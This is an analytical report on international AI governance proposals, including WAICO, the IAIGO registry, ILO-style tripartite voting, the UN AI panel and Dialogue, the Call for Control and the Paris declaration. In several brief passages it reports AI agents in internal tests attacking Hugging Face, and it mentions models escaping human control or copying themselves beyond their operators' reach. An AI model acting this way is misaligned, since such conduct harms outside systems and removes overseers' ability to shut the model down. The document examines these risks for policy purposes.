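The WAICO agreement takes effect only once three states have ratified it, so the states that signed it were legally signatories, not members. Some accounts nonetheless treated WAICO as a working organization from the day of the ceremony. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, calls the 29 signatories "member states".

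China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and China was the first country to do so. Sputnik reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so one more state would be enough. It is unclear whether a third state had ratified or accepted the agreement by early December.

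### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, went through the agreement's main articles in a commentary of August 2026. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to expand cooperation under fair conditions, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI and lists its functions:

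- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- helping members build up their AI skills and institutions
- aligning national AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice
- supporting joint research and open-source AI
- promoting global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework"
- cooperating with other international organizations

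Any state can apply to join, and the Council decides whether to admit it. Magliveras found no criteria that an applicant has to meet. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still pay what it owes.

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, though the Council can create subsidiary bodies. Every member sits on the Council, so members do not have to compete for seats. At its annual session, the Council elects a chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not describe the chair's powers, which Magliveras expects the Council to define in its rules of procedure. He does not discuss how WAICO will choose the head of its Secretariat. Because WAICO has no executive council, that person could have a great deal of influence between annual sessions.

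WAICO's funding rules are unusually open. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn money from cooperative projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, so an AI company could help fund WAICO without having a seat in it. The Council must approve each outside contribution, which must not distort WAICO's purposes.

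### How many votes a decision needs

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when at least two thirds of all members are present. They first try to reach consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. The agreement apparently sets no time limit for these efforts, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the chair 24 hours to find a compromise. Whoever decides that the efforts have failed, presumably the chair, could therefore hurry or delay a vote.

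If all 29 original signatories were members, the quorum would be 20, because two thirds of 29 is 19.3. If 20 members were present and all voted yes or no, a proposal would need 14 votes to reach two thirds. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but 13 of 20 is 65 percent. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because abstentions do not count and 13 of 19 is just over two thirds.

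He also worries about the first months, when WAICO could have only three members and a quorum of two. He writes that one vote in favor could then carry a decision, but with two members present, this is true only if the other abstains. If both vote, they have to agree, because one vote out of two is only half.

| Members | Present | Abstaining | Votes in favor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
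| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 29 | 29 | 0 | 20 |
| 29 | 29 | 8 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| 29 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 38 | 38 | 0 | 26 |
| 38 | 26 | 0 | 18 |

Abstentions matter more than Magliveras's figures suggest. In a session of only 20 members, eight could pass a decision for all 29 if another eight abstained and only four voted against. Abstaining makes a proposal easier to pass, so a state that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to offend its sponsor should stay away or vote no.

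No member, including China, has a veto under these rules. If all 29 states attended and voted, ten could defeat a proposal. Ten could also block it by staying away, because the remaining 19 would be too few for a Council quorum. With three members, any two could outvote the third.

Magliveras's worry about a very small WAICO is still reasonable. The Council has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and decide on applications to join. If it did all this with only three members, China would need the support of just one other state. Countries that ratified later could change the rules only with two thirds of the votes. A signatory that cares about how WAICO is run therefore has a good reason to ratify early.

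### What a decision could oblige a member to do

Members' clearest duty is to pay their contributions, which the Council sets. The scale of contributions binds even states that voted against it, much as the UN General Assembly's budget decisions do.

Apart from those involving money, WAICO's functions are to match, align, coordinate, promote and share. None of these gives the Council an obvious power to order a state to change its laws or stop a training run. If the Council adopted a safety standard for chatbots by 20 votes to 9, the nine states that voted against it would probably be free to ignore it. Xinhua described WAICO in July as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and assured governments that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development or affect their cooperation with other countries.

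Magliveras suggests that WAICO could go further and produce "hard law" on AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty. He is predicting what members might do, and he does not cite an article that gives the Council this power. States rarely accept that an organization can bind them unless its founding treaty explicitly grants that power, and China's assurance also counts against his prediction.

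He also mentions no inspections, sanctions or procedure for settling disputes. His commentary does not cover every article, and the agreement may well have a clause on disputes, since most treaties of this kind do. Powers to inspect or punish would be much more surprising, because the organization's founder promises to avoid unnecessary constraints. On present evidence, WAICO is not a supranational agency. It uses majority voting, as many such agencies do, but it can apparently make very few decisions that bind its members.

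WAICO's standards could still have practical effects. A government with no AI law of its own might copy one into law, and companies that wanted to sell there would have to follow it. A WAICO standard might also have some influence on a WTO dispute, if the judges accepted WAICO as a suitable body to set international standards.

### What the UN sees

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN, and following the Charter's purposes does not make it answerable to the UN.

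António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the AI governance plan Xi proposed in 2023 and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Chinese officials could fairly take his attendance and remarks as encouragement, but his attendance created no legal tie between WAICO and the UN. In the remarks Xinhua quotes, he did not promise WAICO a role in the UN or ask for a UN role in WAICO.

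The agreement refers to convergence with the UN process as a general aim. Magliveras describes no duty to report to the UN and no right for a UN official to attend the Council. Xinhua wrote in July that the members would explore cooperation with the UN, which suggests that nobody had yet negotiated such arrangements. They could still come quickly, as the IAEA's relationship agreement did in 1957. A similar agreement for WAICO would presumably need the approval of the General Assembly, where its 38 founding members hold about a fifth of the votes.

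WAICO could also influence the UN. The UN has its own scientific panel and intergovernmental dialogue on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. Magliveras argues that if WAICO's members agreed on common rules first, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its dialogue, and a panel asked to draft a treaty would have to build partly on WAICO's work. He cites a suggestion in a Carnegie Endowment paper, published before the signing, that China will use WAICO to influence UN discussions. This could happen without any formal link between the two organizations, because states that have agreed on a common position in WAICO can present it at the UN themselves.

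### China's case for the organization

China argues that the benefits of AI are going to too few countries and that existing arrangements leave most governments out. The UN advisory body's count of more than a hundred excluded countries supports the second claim. Those countries usually have no vote on AI, and WAICO offers them one equal to China's.

It also offers them practical help through training, joint research and technical cooperation, which Xinhua's July account lists first among WAICO's three areas of work. The second is cooperation between industries, including on open-source AI, and the third is support for the UN's role and its development goals. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27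 for each of the other 37 founding members if China reserved them all for WAICO. Twenty-seven trained officials could noticeably strengthen a small country's AI regulator, but would do little for a country the size of Indonesia or Brazil.

As a member, a government with few AI experts and little computing power would probably pay a small contribution, could leave with a year's notice and would remain free to work with American or European companies. These terms help to explain why states with very different foreign policies signed, from Iran and Cuba to Brazil and Kenya. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI.

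### A vehicle for Chinese influence?

Critics see WAICO as a Chinese project with an international membership. Magliveras writes that one state devised it and has so far carried it out, and he thinks its promoters are aiming at Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America, with little interest in winning over the West. China Economic Review, summarizing a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called it a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Outlook Business wrote in 2025 that the plan would test whether China could turn its economic strength into lasting influence over the rules for AI.

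The voting rules give these critics little support once WAICO has a large membership, because China would have one vote in 29 or 38 and no veto. China's advantages come from hosting the headquarters, receiving other states' notices of consent, and probably paying for a large part of the work. It would also be the main supplier in a scheme that matches supply with demand. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and few other members have much to sell. If WAICO aligned its members' technical standards with those that Chinese companies already use, those companies could win contracts more easily, and members would find it harder to switch suppliers later.

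This would not necessarily be bad for the members. Many might prefer a cheap Chinese model to an American service they cannot afford, especially if they can download the weights and run the model themselves. A government can also take the training and ignore the guidelines. The risk is greatest for small countries that come to rely on WAICO for both the technology and advice on how to regulate it, since they would have nobody independent to ask whether the technology was safe.

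Magliveras is as critical of the UN as he is of China. He thinks AI needs global regulation, that the UN should have provided it, and that newcomers will try to take over the role because the UN is stuck in pointless discussions. But WAICO is badly placed to take on that role. He doubts that the EU will ever want to join, because it already has binding rules of its own. Without the United States, WAICO also leaves out the companies that develop most of the leading models. It could help China's neighbors and trading partners agree on how to use AI, but a limit on frontier training that only its members accepted would bind Chinese companies but not their American competitors.

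## Proposals that seat companies and scientists beside states

Companies can help fund WAICO, but only states can vote. Several proposals would bring companies, scientists and civil society groups into an AI agency as members or advisers. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that writes treaties on working conditions, has given employers and workers their own votes since 1919, so its record offers some evidence about how this could work.

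### Bayer's organization with four groups of members

Judit Bayer, a law professor in Budapest, wants the EU to start an International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO). She sketched an early version, under a different name, in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), and a fuller one in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026). States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation.

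The IAIGO would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control or one that terrorists misuse. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because she doubts that governments with very different values could agree on them. The founding charter would be a short list of principles on transparency, non-malicious use and minimum safety standards. Regions and industries could add stricter agreements.

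Working groups would write the technical standards. A Rapid-Response Operative Body and a Scientific Crisis Board could meet within hours of a warning, though Bayer does not say what orders either could give.

Under Bayer's proposal, governments would have a veto over "foundational standards" but not over technical enforcement. Companies would help to regulate access to AI models but could not define risk categories on their own. Bayer does not specify the number of seats, the voting rule or how a chair or executive head would be chosen, and she does not mention reports to the UN. She also leaves unclear whether a single government could use the veto. If so, any government could block a standard, but if governments had to use the veto as a group, a majority could overrule the United States or China.

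Bayer considers the EU a good founder because it has experience with regulation and she thinks other countries trust it more than they trust the United States or China. American companies might disagree, since the European Commission is now questioning two of them over security incidents. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* suggests instead that charitable foundations pay for a first version without waiting for governments. Such a body could begin work quickly, but it would have no legal power over anyone.

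### Enforcement through a registry

Bayer thinks international bodies get reliable compliance only when they control something that others need. Her main example is ICANN, which manages internet domain names and can make a website impossible to find by name. AI has no single bottleneck like this, so she proposes creating one around application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model.

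Companies would register the APIs of their high-risk models and accept the IAIGO's principles. If a company broke them, the IAIGO could remove its API from the registry, revoke access keys or put the company on a public list of violators. Bayer also suggests that ICANN create an internet domain, .aiapi, for registered APIs.

This probably would not work without help from governments. ICANN is powerful because nearly everyone on the internet relies on the same directory of names. A company that lost its .aiapi address could move its API to a .com address, and customers could keep using it unless the law or their cloud provider stopped them. In her 2025 version, Bayer suggested leaving enforcement to member states, which would close the gap but depend on the state coercion that her later version tries to avoid.

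Bayer acknowledges that companies could use unregistered APIs or run a model in a closed system. Her registry would also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were part of OpenAI's internal tests, so a registry of public APIs would probably not have stopped them.

### How employers and workers vote in the ILO

Under the ILO's constitution (1919), each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the yearly Conference. Each delegate votes individually. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organizations in the country. If it sends only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, so a government cannot strengthen one side by not sending the other.

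Delegates from the same country sometimes vote three ways. In 2011 the Conference adopted a treaty on domestic workers by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. HRZone's *Charity alliance to push government over forced labour convention* reported that the British government abstained and the CBI, a British employers' group, voted against. According to a London School of Economics blog, all worker representatives voted in favor.

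The International Labour Conference's *Record vote on the Transition from the Informal to the Formal Economy* (2015) shows similar splits. The Conference adopted the recommendation by 484 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions, and Malaysia's employer delegate cast the only vote against it.

| Vote | Country | Government | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic workers, 2011 | United Kingdom | Abstained | Against | For |
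| Informal economy, 2015 | Malaysia | One delegate abstained; no vote from the other | Against | For |
| Informal economy, 2015 | Singapore | Both abstained | No vote | For |
| Informal economy, 2015 | Colombia | Both for | Abstained | For |
| Informal economy, 2015 | Thailand | Both for | Abstained | For |

With 187 member states, a full Conference would have 748 votes. A treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast, or 499 if everyone voted yes or no. Governments hold half the votes, 374, so they could not adopt a treaty alone. But if every employer and worker delegate supported it, 63 governments could adopt it even if the other 124 voted against it.

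The 187 employers could not block a treaty that everyone else supported. Even if all the workers abstained, the governments would have exactly the two thirds they needed, 374 votes out of 561.

Governments can tolerate these rules because an ILO treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In June 2026 the Conference adopted a treaty on gig work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The American government voted against it, arguing that rigid rules would hinder innovation, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The treaty will not bind the United States unless it ratifies.

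The gig-work treaty also regulates AI to some extent. Platforms must tell workers when they use automated systems to evaluate work or make decisions about it, and how far those systems affect working conditions. Workers had wanted more disclosure. Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, an account from the union side, reports that American employers strongly opposed a proposal made during the 2025 negotiations to give workers access to the source code. The final articles on automated systems require much less disclosure, and most employers voted for the treaty.

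Employers and workers also help to run the ILO between Conferences. Under the ILO's constitution, its executive council, the Governing Body, has 28 members from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. Ten of the government seats go to the states "of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body elects a chair and two vice-chairs, one from each of the three groups, and appoints the director-general.

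An employer or worker delegate can complain that a state is breaking a treaty it has ratified, and the ILO's Governing Body may then appoint a commission of inquiry. A state that rejects the commission's recommendations can take the case to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is final. If the state still does not comply, the Governing Body can recommend action to the Conference under Article 33. The ILO has used that article against Myanmar's military government, according to IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference*.

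### Should AI companies have a vote?

Bayer argues that large technology companies control so much computing power, data and infrastructure that governments struggle to regulate them. These companies already lobby governments, and giving them seats would make some of that influence public. She also expects companies to agree on technical standards more easily than rival states do.

Expertise alone is a weak reason to give companies votes, because an agency can consult experts without giving them a vote, as the EU does with its scientific panel. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes a separate organization with the same acronym as Bayer's. It would have a Scientific Advisory Board alongside a General Assembly and an Executive Council.

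A better reason to seat companies is that they may follow a rule more willingly if they helped write it. The employers' votes for the gig-work treaty are some evidence of this, although employers had resisted many of its obligations. But the ILO balances employers against workers, who have opposing interests and their own large organizations. AI companies would sit opposite civil society groups, which usually have less money and no agreed membership.

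If the IAIGO had a council of 40, with ten seats for each group, companies and researchers would hold 20 seats between them. Many AI researchers work for these companies or rely on them for funding and access to models. If the researchers sided with the companies, the two groups could block any measure that needed 21 votes.

The three other groups could also outvote a united bloc of governments by 30 to 10. In the ILO, a government that loses such a vote can refuse to ratify the result. It would be much less likely to accept a binding order to shut down a model on its own territory. A company could face a different problem if its competitors were voting on whether to remove its API from the registry.

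Deciding who fills the seats would also be hard. The ILO can look for the unions and employers' federations that represent the most people in each country, and its Conference can reject a delegate whom a government chose improperly. No comparable organization represents everyone an AI disaster might harm. Bayer proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal, public comment periods and open nominations for working groups, but does not say who would elect the members from research or civil society.

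Company seats would also favor some countries. Bayer writes that these seats would reflect the greater weight of the leading AI powers while states themselves stayed equal. Other governments might well see the seats as extra votes for the United States and China.

### An agency that companies would only advise

Peter Kirchschlaeger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, gives companies a much smaller role. *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024) proposes an agency at the UN that would decide whether AI products may go on the market. He prefers the term "data-based systems" because he thinks the word "intelligence" is misleading.

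The UN General Assembly would elect the IDA's director-general, its Board and the committees that enforce its decisions. A Tripartite Council of representatives from states, companies and civil society would advise the director-general and the Board. The United States and China have no veto in the Assembly, so neither could block a candidate alone.

The IDA could prohibit research projects, send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data", and call for a system to be disconnected if its owner failed to correct a violation. *Project Syndicate's AI Needs UN Oversight* describes a milder version, in which the agency would "help determine" market approval.

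Fines would be a percentage of a state's annual budget or of a company's profit before tax. A company that made a loss would owe nothing, however large its turnover. The EU avoids this by basing its fines on turnover.

Kirchschlaeger wants a UN resolution to adopt the agency's statute. But a General Assembly resolution could not bind states to the statute, so governments would have to accept it themselves. Those with the largest AI industries would have the most to lose, because they would be placing their companies under officials elected mostly by smaller states.

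### An assembly with elected citizens

The campaigner Rufo Guerreschi wants a new assembly to write the treaty before anyone settles the agency's design. His Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed in 2024 that a few states begin the process, much as two American states did in 1786 by calling the meeting that led to the US Constitution. The organizers hoped to start with at least seven states from different parts of the world.

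Citizens would directly elect 20 percent of the assembly's delegates, and a lottery would pick another 5 percent. In an assembly of 200, that would mean 40 elected delegates and 10 chosen by lottery. This is a better way than Bayer's to decide who speaks for the public, though ten people are too few to reflect the population of even a small group of countries.

The assembly would weight votes mainly by population and GDP, but the weight of GDP would fall to zero as literacy and internet access spread. If population and GDP counted equally at first, a country with 2 percent of the members' population and 20 percent of their GDP would start with 11 percent of the votes and end with 2 percent. Early members and AI superpowers would receive temporary advantages. The United States and China could each join at any time, but neither would begin participating until both had joined.

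The treaty would create an organization with three agencies:

- an AI Safety Agency to set standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI
- a laboratory costing more than $15 billion, which states and technology companies would run as a joint venture
- an IT Security Agency to certify secure communications and control systems for advanced AI

Companies would thus be business partners in the laboratory, which would give them a reason to cooperate. But the organization would have a conflict of interest, because it would decide which AI was too dangerous while its own laboratory competed with private ones. It could benefit commercially from banning a rival's model. The Baruch Plan, which Guerreschi cites as a precedent, also combined development with control, but its authority would have had a monopoly on the dangerous work and therefore no lawful competitors.

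### A UN monitor inside the agency

Guerreschi's organization would eventually ask the General Assembly for a place in the UN system but keep "full governance autonomy". Kirchschlaeger comes closer to putting UN representatives inside an agency. The IDA would have a "UN Council" of the UN Secretariat and all UN agencies, which he lists among its organs as a "collaborative body" for the director-general and the Board. The list does not give the UN Council a vote, a right to attend Board meetings, access to inspectors' documents or a duty to report. The IDA itself would report violations to UN member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

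Article 12 of the ILO's constitution lets the organization arrange for representatives of other international bodies to take part in its debates without voting. It doesn't mention access to documents or a duty to report. The UN's representative at the IAEA can also speak but not vote. The UN appointee who oversaw the removal of Syria's chemical weapons had more authority, but only in one country and for less than a year.

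A treaty that created a real monitor would have to say whether the monitor could attend closed emergency meetings, read inspection reports and go to the Security Council without the agency's permission. These rights would be especially useful in an agency where companies had votes, because an outsider could warn governments if the companies were gaining too much influence. Companies would probably resist letting the monitor read inspection reports, which could contain their trade secrets.

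## The United Nations' AI bodies and the 2026 call for a new institution

The UN has two AI bodies, a panel of 40 experts that writes reports and a yearly conference that discusses those reports. Neither can give orders to governments or companies. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating a stronger institution, but they wrote very little about how it would work.

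### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, without a vote. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It requires the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, so the panel can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it. The panel reviews existing research and has no right to test a company's models.

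Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent governments. The selection works as follows:

1. The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria. Governments can nominate people too.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence.
3. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, balanced by region and gender. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN.
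4. The General Assembly appoints them.
5. The members choose two of their own number as co-chairs, so that developed and developing countries have one each. They can also elect as many as three vice-chairs.

The nationality limit allows the United States and China at most two members each, however far ahead their companies are. The IAEA, by contrast, reserves seats for the most advanced states.

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the first list of experts, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without a vote. The list passed on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies voted in favor. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to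 the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject that one person.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first report, which appeared on 1 July. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

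The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The resolution gives them no right to alert the Security Council and does not oblige anyone to respond to a warning. By contrast, the EU's scientific panel, which is also only advisory, can send a formal alert to a regulator with the power to act.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with its climate panel. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries, and each cycle of reports takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel reports every year without government approval of the text. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the AI panel some guidance, but wealthy countries opposed any channel for political influence. Because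 governments do not approve the AI panel's reports, they cannot weaken the findings but can more easily ignore them.

Companies could also exert pressure. Oweke notes that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology firms. They cannot outvote the other 36, but the resolution does not specify how the panel should settle disagreements. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on their own procedures and publish them.

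### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups. At the first meeting, in July 2026, there were delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

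| Question | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits and votes? | 40 experts; no voting rule in the resolution | Governments and other participants; the resolution provides for no vote |
| Who leads? | Two co-chairs, whom the members elect | Two co-chairs, whom the president of the General Assembly appoints for each meeting |
| Whom do decisions bind? | Nobody | Nobody |
| What does the UN see? | A yearly report and up to two briefings of the Assembly | The co-chairs' summary |

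Neither body has an executive head. UN staff support both "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

Neither body can bind states, because the Assembly that created them cannot. The Assembly can reconsider both mandates in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that this is the only point at which the Assembly can review the two bodies and perhaps give them "more teeth", though members can propose new resolutions on AI at any time. Stronger mandates could give the bodies a bigger part in writing principles, but binding rules would still need a treaty or a Security Council decision. Before the review, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities.

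### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organized the request for a stronger institution. Støre recruited other leaders by text message, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Wall Street Journal).

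The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It calls on governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region gain access to expertise. UN members should "explore creating an international institution". This institution could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when AI models cross "capability thresholds", meaning set levels of ability.

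The last request cautiously calls for exploring an institution rather than creating one. Such a body could "enable verification" by developing test methods without sending inspectors, and it could convene states without their deciding anything. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as seeking "binding" oversight, but the Call does not contain that word.

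All four questions about the institution remain open:

- **Seats and votes.** The Call addresses all UN members, which suggests wide membership, but does not mention a council or a voting rule.
- **Chair and executive head.** It mentions neither.
- **Binding force and enforcement.** It does not indicate whether anyone would have to follow the standards or what would happen to a state or company that broke them.
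- **Ties to the UN.** UN members would "build on existing international mechanisms", but the new body could end up inside the UN or outside it.

The capability threshold also needs work. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a hospital's computers without human help, and a company finds during testing that its new model can do this. The Call does not assign anyone to define the test, make the company report the result or decide whether the result is serious enough for a meeting. It also does not provide for a pause while governments talk, so the company could continue training.

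Most of the draft treaties instead set thresholds in FLOP, which an agency can estimate before a training run starts. Testers can measure a model's abilities only once it is at least partly trained. But a capability threshold follows the danger more closely and does not become outdated as algorithms improve.

The Call was presumably easier to sign because it left so much open. Its first supporters included Germany, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya, which had also signed the Shanghai treaty. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on the list of 21 September. The list has grown since, and so has the list of signatories to a declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris in November.

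| Text | Date of count | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission |
| Call for Control | 22 September 2026 | 21 states and the Commission |
| Call for Control | 20 November 2026 | 32 states and the Commission |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies |
| Paris Declaration | 20 November 2026 | 17 states and 10 AI developers |

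The second count comes from *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the two latest come from *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

### A framework convention

Five days after the Call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". In his view, it is too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake. He added that the world might need a body to set technical standards, and mentioned the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, as examples.

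A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. Its members later add specific duties in separate treaties called protocols, and each state decides whether to join each one. The best-known example is the UN's climate convention. The General Assembly opened negotiations in December 1990, and governments adopted the text in May 1992. The first binding limits on emissions came in the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in February 2005. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol. The convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they usually decide by consensus.

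This design lets a cautious power join early, because the first treaty requires little of it. But that power can then refuse every protocol that would constrain it. The climate negotiations took just over fourteen years to bring binding limits into force. At that pace, negotiations for an AI convention that began in December 2026 would bring its first limits into force in 2041.

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from a Canadian research institute called CIGI, try to avoid this delay. They want governments to develop a protocol on public safety together with the convention, and to adopt both as soon as possible. The protocol could sort AI into four levels of risk:

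| Level of risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | Licenses under common safety standards |
| Very high | Only an international laboratory may develop or run the AI |
| Extreme | Nobody may develop it until sufficient safety measures exist |

A council, advised by a scientific commission, would make the main political decisions. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A separate mechanism would settle disputes, giving states a protection that the treaties drafted at MIRI lack. The joint laboratory resembles the Baruch Plan's authority, since private companies and national governments would have to leave the most dangerous permitted work to it.

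The third level would be the hardest to accept. A company whose next model fell into it would have to drop the project or hand it to a laboratory the company did not control. Governments would therefore argue over where the third level should begin, and the council would need a way to change that threshold as AI improved.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states start the protocol, but think it must eventually apply everywhere so that no country can impose unacceptable risks on the others. Because a treaty does not bind states that stay out, the core group would need trade pressure like the IAIO's, which would be weak without the United States.

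### Carney's and OpenAI's ideas

According to Zeff and colleagues, Carney wants a worldwide body for "technology stability" that would help set norms and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. It has no founding treaty, and its members carry out its recommendations through their own laws. A similar body for AI could begin quickly and would not need the approval of the whole UN, but it would leave out most countries unless its founders chose a wider membership.

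Carney raised global AI governance with Xi Jinping on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that the Canadian account of the meeting contained a promise of closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. Euronews reported Carney's warning the next day (*Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026).

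OpenAI had already backed the idea of a body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May, following Bloomberg, that governments would use the body to develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policies on high-risk uses. A forum could do these tasks without binding powers.

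Including the United States and China from the start would avoid the main weakness of a club of middle powers. But American leadership could mean anything from hosting the secretariat to holding the chair permanently or having a veto. China would be unlikely to accept a permanent American chair, especially now that it has founded its own organization. The American government has since rejected global governance of AI in very broad terms.

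### What the signatories in Paris promised

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that produced a declaration. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and two permanent members of the UN Security Council, France and the United Kingdom.

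The companies' firmest promise is to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This covers internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Such tests may fall outside the EU's AI Act. But the promise applies only to operations within the company's control, so it would not help with a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

Other promises have larger gaps:

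- Companies will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that lets in few outside testers could argue that it already complies.
- Signatories will comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, which adds little in a country whose authorities have set none.
- They will build a common framework for evaluating models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, but the text sets no deadline.
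- On serious incidents, they recognize the value of sharing information and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The declaration creates no institution, gives the UN no role and contains no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it for lacking enforcement power, and that the signatories did not agree on shared limits to risk. By 10 November, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. American companies can thus make international promises that their government has not joined, but no other signatory can hold them to those promises.

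### Bridgetown and the Secretary-General's deadline

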